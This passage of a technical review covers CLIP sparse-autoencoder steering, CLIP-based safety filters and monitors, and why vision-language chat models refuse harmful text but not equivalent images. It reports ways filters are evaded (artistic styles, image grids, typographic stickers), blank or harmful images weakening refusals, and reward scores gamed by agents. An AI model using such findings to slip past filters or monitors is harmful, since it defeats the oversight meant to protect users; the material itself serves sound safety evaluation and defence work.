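Joseph and colleagues sampled a quarter of the SAE's 49,152 features and a quarter of the layer's 768 neurons. The features could steer CLIP to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons to about 50. They emphasise this more than tenfold difference, but the sample had about 12,000 features and only 192 neurons, so each neuron reached more words on average than each feature. Because the SAE is so much larger, it still offers more words to choose from, which helps an operator who needs a particular concept.

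### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and written words

Joseph and colleagues then used their SAEs to remove unwanted influences on classification. They tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, where CLIP had to classify gender without being misled by blond hair. For each task, they compared each feature's average activation on pictures with and without the unwanted property. They set the feature to zero if the difference exceeded a threshold, which they chose using separate validation pictures.

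The strict version of the test uses the threshold that most improves both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed version allows accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4% if that helps the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the best layer in each case.

| Set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
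| Nothing | 77.8 | 77.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Selected neurons | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Random SAE features | 77.8 | 78.9 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Selected SAE features | 81.1 | 86.7 | 24.6 | 36.6 |

The random features had almost no effect, so the selection found features that matter, but the strict gains are small. All the CelebA figures are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 photos. If so, an increase from 77.8% to 81.1% means six more photos classified correctly. The best layer and SAE were also chosen using the test results, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user should expect.

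On Waterbirds, the model still misclassified almost two-thirds of the worst group even after the relaxed edit. Removing whole location heads helped much more in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment, but they used a larger model. Background information is probably spread over many features and layers, and Joseph and colleagues edited only one layer at a time.

To defend against typographic attacks, the researchers set 495 SAE features in the last layer to zero, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling. Defense-Prefix, another defence, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same datasets. The SAE edit alone beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, or one or two photos, although the paper claims state-of-the-art performance. Combining the two defences reached 88% on Disentangling and matched the better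 of the two on the other datasets. The SAE edit reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points.

### Changing a chat model's answers through its vision encoder

To steer with one feature, an operator needs to find one that represents a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed the MonoSemanticity score for this. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with DINOv2 and weighted by how strongly each pair activates the feature.

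Suppose three pictures have activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two show koalas and have a similarity of 0.9. The third shows a truck, and its similarities to the koala pictures are 0.1 and 0.2. Each pair's weight is the product of its activations, so the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08. The score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.2)/0.98, or about 0.76. The truck only lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.76 because the feature barely responds to it.

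In the five places examined in CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, the best original neuron scored only 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Size doesn't fully explain this gap, because about 90% of the SAE's features still scored higher than the original neurons when it had as many features as the layer had neurons.

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers asked 71 people a total of 1,000 questions. Each question showed two grids, each containing the 16 pictures that most activated a different feature, and asked which grid looked more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore good at separating clear features from muddled ones, but not at ranking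 features with similar scores. It also measures only what activates a feature, not what effect the feature has when used for steering.

To test steering, Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and left the language model unchanged. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a "pencil" feature at every image position, the poem began to include attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils.

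They also measured the effect with one-word descriptions. For each steered feature, they computed the CLIP similarity between LLaVA's answer and the pictures that activate the feature most. With the white image, steering 1,000 features one at a time raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of pictures and class names average 0.283, so steering closed about two-thirds of the gap. Results on ordinary ImageNet pictures were similar.

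For safety, it matters more whether an operator can suppress a concept, and the evidence for this consists of examples. In a photo of a chopping board with knives and strawberries, lowering the "knife" feature below zero made LLaVA leave out the knives but still describe the board and the strawberries. At intermediate settings, it called the knives wooden utensils. In another photo, it first mistook a laptop for a computer monitor and then left it out. Pach and colleagues suggest that such edits could filter harmful content before it reaches the language model. A user would then get a confident description with the dangerous object missing or misnamed, and no sign that anything had been filtered. The edit also doesn't affect mentions of a knife in the user's question.

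### Adding the concepts an operator needs

Kulkarni and colleagues fill the gaps in an SAE's vocabulary with a concept-bottleneck SAE, which combines discovered features with requested ones:

1. Train an ordinary SAE, and score every feature on how well its name fits and how well it steers a chat model.
2. Delete the features with the lowest combined scores.
3. Freeze the rest, and train a small second autoencoder next to them, with one feature for each word on the operator's list.

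The second autoencoder is trained to restore the reconstruction quality lost in step 2, make each new feature respond to its word, and make the new features usable for steering. Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over ordinary SAEs. They tested steering with LLaVA models and with UnCLIP, a system that generates images from CLIP's image embeddings.

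An operator could use this to request a "grenade" feature instead of relying on training to produce one. But step 2 deletes features only from the SAE, not from CLIP itself. The steering score also measures how well a feature inserts a concept, and other features may represent grenades too. This may also be why Gentile and colleagues' edits to attention heads had so little effect on unsafe searches. Before relying on a "grenade" feature, an operator should set it to zero on real photos of grenades and check whether a newly trained probe, or the chat model itself, can still recognise them.

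## Can CLIP's score serve as a safety monitor?

CLIP's similarity score can work as a rough first filter for some kinds of image, such as nudity. The evidence that it can detect dangerous situations is much weaker. In the most careful test so far, a score meant to warn of crashes seemed to depend mainly on something other than crash risk.

Most of these monitors share one design. The operator writes captions for what should raise an alarm, and often some for what is acceptable. A program compares each image's embedding $x$ with the caption embeddings and acts on the result. With a group of safe captions $P$ and a group of danger captions $N$, a common score is the margin

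$$m=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P}x\cdot t-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N}x\cdot t$$

The program might block the image, send it to a human reviewer or change the reward of a robot in training. In each case, the operator treats the image's resemblance to a description as evidence that the description is true.

### Filtering datasets, generated images and uploads

The similarity filter that LAION's curators applied to their web data removes mismatched captions, so a violent picture with an accurate caption passes. To flag unsafe pictures, LAION uses separate classifiers, which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested along with several others. Three of them use CLIP in different ways:

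- Stable Diffusion's safety filter compares each generated image with 20 fixed concepts $c_k$, such as "nude", and blocks it if $x\cdot c_k>\tau_k$ for any of them, where $\tau_k$ is that concept's threshold.
- Q16 replaces written captions with two learned vectors, one for morally positive images and one for negative ones, and picks the closer.
- LAION's NSFW ("not safe for work") detector is a linear probe on the image embeddings. It uses no text, so the modality gap can't distort its threshold.

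Three of the researchers labelled the test set of about 10,000 images by hand. The real photos came from LAION-5B and the AI-generated images from Lexica, an online gallery. The table gives F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a classifier finds every unsafe image and raises no false alarms. It also includes GPT-4V, a chat model that OpenAI has since replaced, for comparison.

| Category | CLIP-based classifier | Its F1, real | Its F1, generated | GPT-4V, real | GPT-4V, generated |
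|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Sexual | LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Violence | Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Shocking | Q16 | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Hate | Q16 | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |

The CLIP-based filters did fairly well on sexual content and badly on hate and self-harm, where the meaning of an image often depends on a symbol or its context. Many of the errors seemed to occur because the generated images showed nudity or violence in an artistic style or combined several pictures in a grid. Qu and colleagues took real unsafe photos, of which only 17 were usable, and repainted them in the style of an oil painting or rearranged them into grids. Three classifiers trained on real images generally missed more of the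 altered photos as the changes grew stronger.

Social media platforms need the same kind of classifier for users' uploads, where false alarms matter more because most uploads are harmless. On the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe ones. At those rates, if one upload in 1,000 were hateful, only about 0.4% of Q16's alarms would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because the researchers collected their safe images with searches for unsafe content, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary photos. Still, a platform could hardly delete images based on such an alarm.

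### CLIP as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to supply the reward. At each step, they rendered a picture of a simulated humanoid robot and rewarded the agent with the cosine $x\cdot g$ between the picture and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

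They also tried a version that reduces the influence of irrelevant details. It uses a second sentence with embedding $b$, such as "a humanoid robot", and projects the picture's embedding onto the line through $b$ and $g$. If $p$ is the projection, the reward is

$$R=1-\tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha p+(1-\alpha)x-g\big\rVert^2$$

With $\alpha=0$, the score equals the plain cosine, and with $\alpha=1$, it depends only on the picture's position between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling". Intermediate values generally agreed best with human labels, which makes sense if the direction between two sentences captures only part of the visual difference.

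With the plain cosine as its reward, the robot learned five of eight tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits, with a 100% success rate. It succeeded at "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. One of the researchers judged success, using the version of each agent that had earned the most CLIP reward.

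The result depended heavily on the encoder and the rendering. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, and the success rate with the other three was zero. Agreement with human labels improved gradually with model size, but it did not predict the size at which the robot would start to succeed. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

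A reward must be more robust than a filter, because the agent searches for whatever raises it. If some odd posture scores higher than kneeling, the agent will tend to learn that posture. Rocamonde and colleagues left this kind of robustness to future work and recommended independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

### Can CLIP warn of a collision?

Driving simulators usually register a cost only when a car hits something, so a score that rose before a collision would be valuable. In a June 2026 preprint, *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming claimed that CLIP provides one. They trained simulated cars to maximise reward while keeping the average collision cost per episode below a budget of 25. The training program raises the collision penalty when the cost is over budget and lowers the penalty when the cost is under.

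CLIP's scores entered the training in two places. The average score of the danger captions nudged the penalty, and the safe captions' average score $s_+$ added a bonus to the reward $r$ at each step:

$$\tilde r=r+0.1\,\kappa\,\frac{s_++1}{2},\qquad \kappa=\big|2\sigma(100\,m)-1\big|$$

The factor $\kappa$ is meant to express confidence. It is about 0.76 for margins of both 0.02 and −0.02, so it measures how far apart the two groups of captions score but not which group scores higher.

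In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) withdrew much of the claim. The table compares the paper's results on MetaDrive, a driving simulator. A catastrophe is an episode whose cost exceeds four times the budget.

| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophes without CLIP (%) | Catastrophes with CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| Medium | 26.0 | 28.0 |
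| Hard | 31.6 | 19.4 |

The June preprint had reported a drop from 41% to 26% on Medium and no benefit on Hard, nearly the reverse of these results. Training variability may explain part of the difference, since two sets of runs with the same settings differed by about 7 to 8 points. Some of the gain on Hard may also come from cars doing less, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

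The danger captions had practically no effect on the penalty. They contributed $0.01(\bar c-0.5)$ to each update, where $\bar c$ is their rescaled average score. On FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack, $\bar c$ was 0.624, so they contributed 0.00124. The main term, the difference between the collision cost and the budget, was typically about 15 in magnitude. Averaging over thousands of steps would also have erased any early warning, even from a perfect detector.

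The June preprint's main result on FormulaOne had a more basic problem, because the reward used to judge the method included the CLIP bonus. The best configuration had low cost and a reported reward of 31.8. Without the bonus, Tetteh and Fleming measured a reward of 0.06, and none of the cars they evaluated completed even the first stage of the track.

### The October audit

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, an October 2026 preprint, Tetteh and Fleming asked what the score responds to. They used driving policies (an agent's learned rules for choosing actions) trained without the score, so it couldn't have influenced how the cars drove. For the main test, they recorded 180 FormulaOne episodes from three of these policies and scored the frames with CLIP's ViT-B/32 model.

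The eight captions included "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" and "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The recordings contained 130 isolated contacts, each preceded by at least 20 steps without contact. The researchers compared the frames before each contact with contact-free frames from the same episode. They repeated the comparison with frames matched on the distance and direction of the nearest hazard, and on the time to contact with hazards ahead.

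The confidence $\kappa$ fell about 20 steps before contact and stayed low, with no sharper change as contact approached. The drop was 0.160 before matching and between 0.131 and 0.153 afterwards. The score therefore carries some information about upcoming contacts that hazard distance alone doesn't explain.

A hazard detector should react most when a hazard is close, but CLIP's score dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and by only 0.34 when it was near, with a confidence interval that includes zero in the near case. Tetteh and Fleming didn't formally test the difference, so the order is only suggestive. They attribute it to the captions, nearly all of which describe a racing car on a track. A car that has turned away from the track no longer matches that description, even if the barrier it will hit is still far away.

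Rewriting the captions gave stronger evidence for this explanation. The table shows how each group's average score on the same frames changed before contact, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Change before contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Safe, negated ("is not centered on the track…") | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Danger | −0.23 | −0.55 to +0.10 |
| Absurd ("the racecar is made of cheese") | −0.36 | −0.73 to +0.00 |
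| Unrelated ("a bowl of fruit on a wooden table") | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |

Negating the safe captions barely changed the result, as expected from an encoder that mostly ignores "not". Scores for the danger captions didn't rise before a crash, and scores for the two that mention a collision without describing the track showed no clear change.

The researchers also scored the frames against the average of all eight captions, which doesn't distinguish safe from dangerous. Across nine policies, the score along this shared direction dropped by 0.42, or 73% of the margin's 0.58 drop. A score that doesn't measure danger would therefore have given a similar warning. This doesn't mean the shared direction makes up 73% of the margin, because subtracting one group of captions from the other cancels whatever they all have in common.

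The division into safe and dangerous captions still contributed to the drop. Of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two groups of four, the original gave the third-largest drop, and the average was only 0.11. But simple measurements of the picture also fell before contact. Edge density dropped by 0.67 standard deviations and the variation in pixel values by 0.53, compared with 1.10 for the margin in the same three-policy test. Three policies were too few to establish that the margin was better than either measurement.

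### How far the audit's result extends

All the evidence comes from simulators, and the caption rewrites used only one small encoder, ViT-B/32. That encoder places the safe and danger captions close together, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two group averages. In the larger ViT-L/14, the similarity is 0.91, and the danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact. The rise could reflect real hazard detection, but nobody has run the same controls on the larger model.

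The camera's viewpoint also matters, in ways the researchers couldn't predict. They rendered the same FormulaOne episodes from four viewpoints, and only the driver's view showed a clear drop in CLIP's score. In a second environment, three of the four views did. In a third, only the two overhead views did, and the driver's view showed no drop. MetaDrive's own overhead view showed no change before any of 416 contacts. Making the hazards taller, and so easier to see from the driver's view, didn't shift the advantage towards that view as expected.

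### Better driving without better perception

If the score doesn't detect hazards, something else must explain why it seemed to reduce catastrophes on MetaDrive Hard. To find out what, Tetteh and Fleming trained new cars there, setting the confidence $\kappa$ in different ways, and tested each for 200 episodes.

| Confidence used for the bonus | Cars trained | Catastrophes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 28.1 |
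| Calculated from the current frame | 10 | 19.2 |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6 |
| Replayed from a different episode | 15 | 21.0 |

A fixed number did about as well as the real confidence. The 1.6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance ($p=0.71$), though the experiment was too small to prove them equal. The improvement over no bonus was 10.6 points ($p=0.036$). Its size is uncertain because it is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect.

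Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the gain can arise without visual information from the current frame. This may be slightly too strong, because in the September formula $\kappa$ multiplies the safe captions' score, which also comes from the current frame. If the October experiment used the same formula, fixing $\kappa$ still left a very small amount of visual information in the bonus. Raising the cosine from 0.25 to 0.27 would change the bonus only from 0.0531 to 0.0540 per step.

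A nearly constant bonus can still change what an agent learns, for example by rewarding it for keeping an episode going. Better driving therefore isn't evidence that the score can detect hazards, and using the same score to trigger an emergency brake might not help.

### Is the score responding to the object or the background?

A filter for still images can also respond to the setting instead of the object. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, developed a way to check this, called cluster-based concept importance (CCI). It groups an image's patches by the similarity of their embeddings, so that one group might cover a bird and another the water. It then hides one group at a time by blocking attention to its patches in every layer. If the image's score with a caption is $s$ at first and $s_k$ with group $k$ hidden, the group's importance is

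$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Suppose a photo of a gun in a dark alley scores 0.30 with "a photo of a weapon". Hiding the gun lowers the score to 0.28, and hiding the alley lowers it to 0.21. The gun's importance is its share of the two drops combined, 0.02/0.11, or 18%, and the alley's is 82%. The filter would classify this photo correctly but would probably miss a gun on a kitchen table.

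To test whether CCI finds the regions that matter, the researchers replaced the pixels it ranked highest with noise. CLIP's accuracy fell more than when they used the rankings from any other method they compared. They then used CCI to sort CLIP's mistakes by whether the heat map for the wrong label mostly overlapped the object or the background. On ImageNet, background-driven mistakes made up only 9.1% of errors, while confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, made up 46.6%.

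The share of errors caused by the background rises when the object is small. The researchers used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of background, then varied their size, position and angle. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the background caused 14.0% of errors at the original size and 38.2% when the size varied. Accuracy also fell from 47.9% to 22.1%, so mistakes caused by the background rose from about 7% of all images to about 30%. The problem remained in a model with newer training, SigLIP 2 with high-resolution input, where the share rose from 20.3% to 39.3%. The edited images may contain artefacts that make them harder than real photos, but the pattern is a concern for moderation, where a knife or a hateful symbol may fill only a small part of the picture.

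### Tests before use

Overall accuracy can hide all of these problems, so an operator should run more specific tests before relying on a CLIP-based monitor:

1. Set the threshold on labelled images from the place where the monitor will run, not on sentences. Count misses and false alarms separately for each category, and calculate how many alarms would be correct at the expected rate of unsafe images.
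2. Replace the captions with negated, absurd and unrelated ones. If "the car is not driving safely" gives the same results as "the car is driving safely", the score isn't measuring safety.
3. Use pairs of images that differ only in the hazard, such as the same kitchen with and without a person holding a knife. For a moving system, match frames on distance and check that the score changes more as the hazard gets closer.
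4. Hide the hazard and then the background. Hiding the hazard should change the score more.
5. Vary the camera, the size of the object and any writing in the picture, including a sticker that names something harmless.
6. Compare the monitor with a linear probe trained on the same labelled images, and with simple measurements such as edge density. If the score guides training, also compare it with a constant.
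7. Judge any agent trained on the score by a separate measure of safety and of progress, with the score's own bonus left out.

The operator needs to repeat these tests after changing the encoder, captions or camera, because each change altered the score in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments.

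## What does a chat model inherit from a CLIP vision encoder?

A chat model can inherit its vision encoder's blind spots, though it also makes visual mistakes of its own. Its refusals come from the language model, and they often fail when the prompt includes an image. Experiments link this failure to how developers connect the encoder to the language model, but a lack of safety training on images may explain just as much.

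### How developers connect the two models

In a LLaVA-type chat model, a small network called the connector joins the vision encoder to the language model. It converts each patch vector to the same size as the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes the results together with the user's words. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector is a two-layer MLP, and an image takes up 576 positions in the language model's input.

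Training usually has two stages, as Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. In the first, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, using pictures with captions. If $H$ stands for the patch vectors and $f$ for the connector, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P\big(\text{caption}\mid f(H)\big)$$

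where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to the caption. In the second stage, the model learns to follow instructions about pictures, and training also changes the language model.

This loss only trains the connector to produce outputs that lead to the right caption, so the vectors for a photo of a gun don't have to resemble the vectors for the word "gun". The photo and the word can therefore produce the same description but different internal states, and safety training done on text may not carry over to the photo.

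### Pictures that CLIP can barely tell apart

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two image collections for pairs of images with nearly identical CLIP embeddings (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different DINOv2 embeddings (below 0.6). They chose 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A chat model scored a point only if it answered correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing would give 25%.

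People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. Every chat model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below chance, which is 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. A score below chance makes sense for a model that can't tell the two pictures in a pair apart, because it would give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

The researchers also tested CLIP-style models directly, on 135 pairs in nine categories such as orientation, counting and colour. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched 19.3% of the pairs with the right descriptions, and the best model, trained on DFN data, matched 39.3%. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-style encoders, tended to fail in the same categories as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

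That correlation is based on only nine categories, some of which may be hard for any vision system. Each category has just 15 pairs, so one pair changes a category's score by 6.67 points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the category scores individually. For example, OpenAI's model scored 53.3% on colour at one image resolution and 20.0% at a higher one.

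The difference between two pictures can still reach the chat model when their embeddings have a cosine of 0.95, because the model reads patch vectors, which can differ even when the final embeddings nearly coincide. There is better evidence that the encoder matters from an experiment in which Tong and colleagues blended DINOv2's features into LLaVA. With the same training set-up, the model answered more of the paired questions correctly. Adding the two sets of features together made it worse at following instructions, but alternating CLIP and DINOv2 vectors avoided this.

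The chat models in that study are now outdated, but the test is still in use. In November 2026, Brown and colleagues reported scores of 51.3% for a model with a 1.7-billion-parameter language backbone and an encoder trained from scratch, and 63.0% for one trained with about nine times the compute. These scores are probably the percentage of individual questions answered correctly, for which guessing would give 50%. If so, small models still struggle with such pairs, even without a CLIP encoder.

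*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) examined more broadly how much a chat model's performance depends on its encoder. It combined 70 frozen encoders with each of three small language models and tested all 210 chat models on 11 benchmarks. Tests of the encoder alone predicted the chat models' results only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.60.

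A different measure predicted the chat models' results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.90. For each picture, it counted how many of the most similar pictures, judged by the encoder's patch vectors, also had the most similar captions, judged by the language model. An encoder's usefulness seems to depend on whether it groups pictures the way the language model groups their captions. But the 70 encoders differed widely, so the measure may not show which of two good encoders is better.

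### Visual information that never reaches the answer

When a chat model answers a question about a picture wrongly, its encoder may still have captured the relevant information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined values, the vectors that attention heads copy from the image positions. In most chat models the picture comes before the question, so these values don't depend on what the user asks.

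The values were tested on tasks such as outlining objects and matching points between two pictures. The table gives results for LLaVA-OneVision, whose vision encoder is a SigLIP encoder that was trained further.

| Source of the vectors | Outlining objects (Pascal-5i) | Matching points (SPair-71K) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SigLIP | 27.3 | 41.6 |
| Further-trained encoder, after the connector | 24.2 | 36.9 |
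| Best values in the language model | 26.2 | 46.1 |

Some visual information was lost before it reached the language model, which made up for part or all of the loss. The comparison can't separate the effect of the connector from that of the further training. The last row is also a favorable estimate, because it gives the best result from any head in any layer.

The study found that for 33.3% of the art style questions in BLINK, a test of visual perception, the language model held the information it needed but didn't use it in the answer. Putting text before the picture improved the values on three tasks. An operator whose model keeps missing a detail could therefore try naming it before the picture instead of after.

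### Two ways that refusals fail

A picture can interfere with refusals by making the model answer a harmful written request that it would refuse without the picture, or by containing the harmful content itself.

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) gives an example of the first. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 15 of 100 harmful written questions, and to 34 when a blank image accompanied them. A blank image has no content, so the increase can't come from misreading it.

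The paper attributes the effect to the modality gap, but supports this only with plots of LLaVA's internal states, in which the blank image makes harmful and harmless questions harder to tell apart. Those states arise inside the language model, so the plots aren't evidence about the gap between CLIP's own image and text embeddings.

The paper's defence uses text alone to find the directions that separate 64 harmful questions from 64 harmless ones. It then shifts the model's internal states along these directions when a question looks harmful. Harmful answers fell from 34 to 6 out of 100 with the blank image, and from 72 to 6 on requests that needed both a picture and text. Directions found in text can thus trigger refusals even when a picture is present. But the main results cover only harmful answers and fluency, so they don't show how many harmless questions the model would start to refuse.

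### The same content as text and as an image

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied the second kind of failure in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, blood, pornography and similar subjects, and had a chat model caption each one. They then asked three chat models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or its caption, and counted how often the models avoided a harmful response. The table gives the percentages for guns.

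| Chat model | Caption, language model alone | Caption, chat model | Picture, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4 | 86.9 | 5.7 |

The models' refusals on text didn't carry over to pictures, even in Qwen-VL-Chat, which had the strongest ones. Visual training hadn't erased the refusals, since it barely changed how the models handled text. The comparison between text and pictures isn't perfectly matched, because a caption can name a gun outright, while the model has to recognise it in a picture.

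To find where refusals begin, Xu and colleagues converted the internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. They looked for the first layer in which the probability of words such as "sorry" rose the most. When they blocked attention to the harmful words in those layers, the models refused far less often. Blocking it in other layers reduced refusals less.

In the same layers, the average state for a picture was much less similar to the average state for its caption than the two were in CLIP. That comparison is weak, since cosines from two different spaces have no common scale. The intervention is more informative. The researchers added the caption's average state to the state at every image position,

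$$I_k'=I_k+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}T_j$$

where $I_k$ is the state at image position $k$ and $T_1,\dots,T_m$ are the states of the caption's words. The models then refused harmful pictures much more often, especially when the edit was in the layers where refusals begin.

This shows that information from text can trigger a refusal when it is placed at the image positions. It doesn't show that poor image–text alignment had prevented the refusal, because the edit also gives the model the caption's content, including the word "gun". Adding the states of an unrelated harmful caption would help distinguish these two explanations.

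Xu and colleagues also trained a model to bring these states together. Their method, TGA, finds an existing text related to each picture and puts it in the prompt. It then trains the picture's states to resemble those of a caption written for the picture. With $I$, $C$ and $R$ for the average states of the picture, the caption and the retrieved text, the extra loss in each layer is

$$-\cos(I,C)+\log\big(1+e^{\cos(R,C)-\cos(I,C)}\big)$$

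The second term rewards the picture for being closer to the caption than the retrieved text is. If $\cos(R,C)$ is 0.7, raising $\cos(I,C)$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the total loss from about 0.30 to −0.16.

The resulting model avoided harmful responses to 30.8% of the gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. Its rate was still well below the language model's 52.5% on captions. TGA's database also contained 5,000 harmful texts, so a dangerous picture could add a harmful description to the prompt. These descriptions don't account for the whole gain, because TGA without retrieved texts still beat LLaVA-1.5, and giving such texts to LLaVA-1.5 didn't help it much.

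### Reducing the gap inside the chat model

Yang and colleagues tested whether models with a larger gap between image and text vectors are less safe. They measured this gap in every layer of the language model, comparing both the averages and the spread of the vectors. It is different from the modality gap in CLIP's output space, and a chat model could have a large gap of one kind and a small gap of the other.

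Across five chat models, the gap correlated at 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.78 when the gap was measured after the first training stage, which had changed only the connector. With five models, unrelated quantities would reach a correlation of 0.71 or more, in either direction, about 18% of the time. The models also differed in training data and methods, so the correlation alone is weak evidence.

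Their method, ReGap, is an actual intervention. During the first stage, it adds a penalty on the average squared distance between the image vectors $f_a$ and the caption's word vectors $t_b$. The penalty can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert f_a-t_b\rVert^2=\frac1m\sum_{a=1}^{m}\lVert f_a-\bar t\,\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average of the word vectors and the constant depends only on the text. Yang and colleagues describe this as fine-grained matching, but the right-hand side shows that it pulls every patch of a picture towards the same point. It makes image vectors more like text in general, without teaching the model which word belongs to which patch.

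The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5. SimCLIP is an image encoder trained to resist small pixel changes.

| Set-up | Harmful text with a related photo | Harmless text, harmful content in the image | Harmful request moved into the image | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| No defence | 68.3 | 31.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| ReGap | 52.0 | 29.8 | 58.8 | 44.8 |
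| SimCLIP | 56.8 | 30.2 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| ReGap and SimCLIP | 38.5 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 33.5 |

ReGap removed only about 15% of the difference between the undefended model and text alone. It helped most when the harmful request was in the text, and hardly at all when the harm was in the image. We would expect this if the penalty makes pictures less disruptive without making their content easier to judge. But in ShareGPT4V, another chat model, ReGap cut unsafe answers to requests moved into the image from 46.9% to 35.1%.

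The two methods together reduced unsafe answers by more than the sum of their separate effects, so both the encoder and the connector seem to matter. The combined rate of 33.5% is still far from the text-only rate of 12.4%, although the paper claims that such combinations match text-only safety on every benchmark. ReGap also lowered the average score on ten general tests from 49.6 to 48.5.

Yang and colleagues also applied the penalty to deeper layers. On harmful text with related photos, 63.2% of answers were unsafe with the penalty on the first three layers and 63.5% with it on the last layer, compared with 52.0% with it at the input. They didn't report testing the middle layers alone, so it's unclear whether the gap matters most where refusals begin.

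### Following a safety judgement through the model

Some requests become dangerous only when paired with a picture. With a photo of a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes it unsafe. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (preprint, October 2026), Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues built 57 pairs that differ in one word or number and 60 that differ in the image, such as a changed traffic light. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether each combination of request and image was safe.

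To trace the judgement, they copied internal states from the safe version of a pair into the unsafe version. If $P_s$ and $P_u$ are the model's original probabilities of "safe" for the two versions, and $P'$ is the probability after copying, the effect is

$$R=\frac{P'-P_u}{P_s-P_u}$$

With $P_s=0.9$, $P_u=0.2$ and $P'=0.55$, for example, the copied state has moved the judgement halfway.

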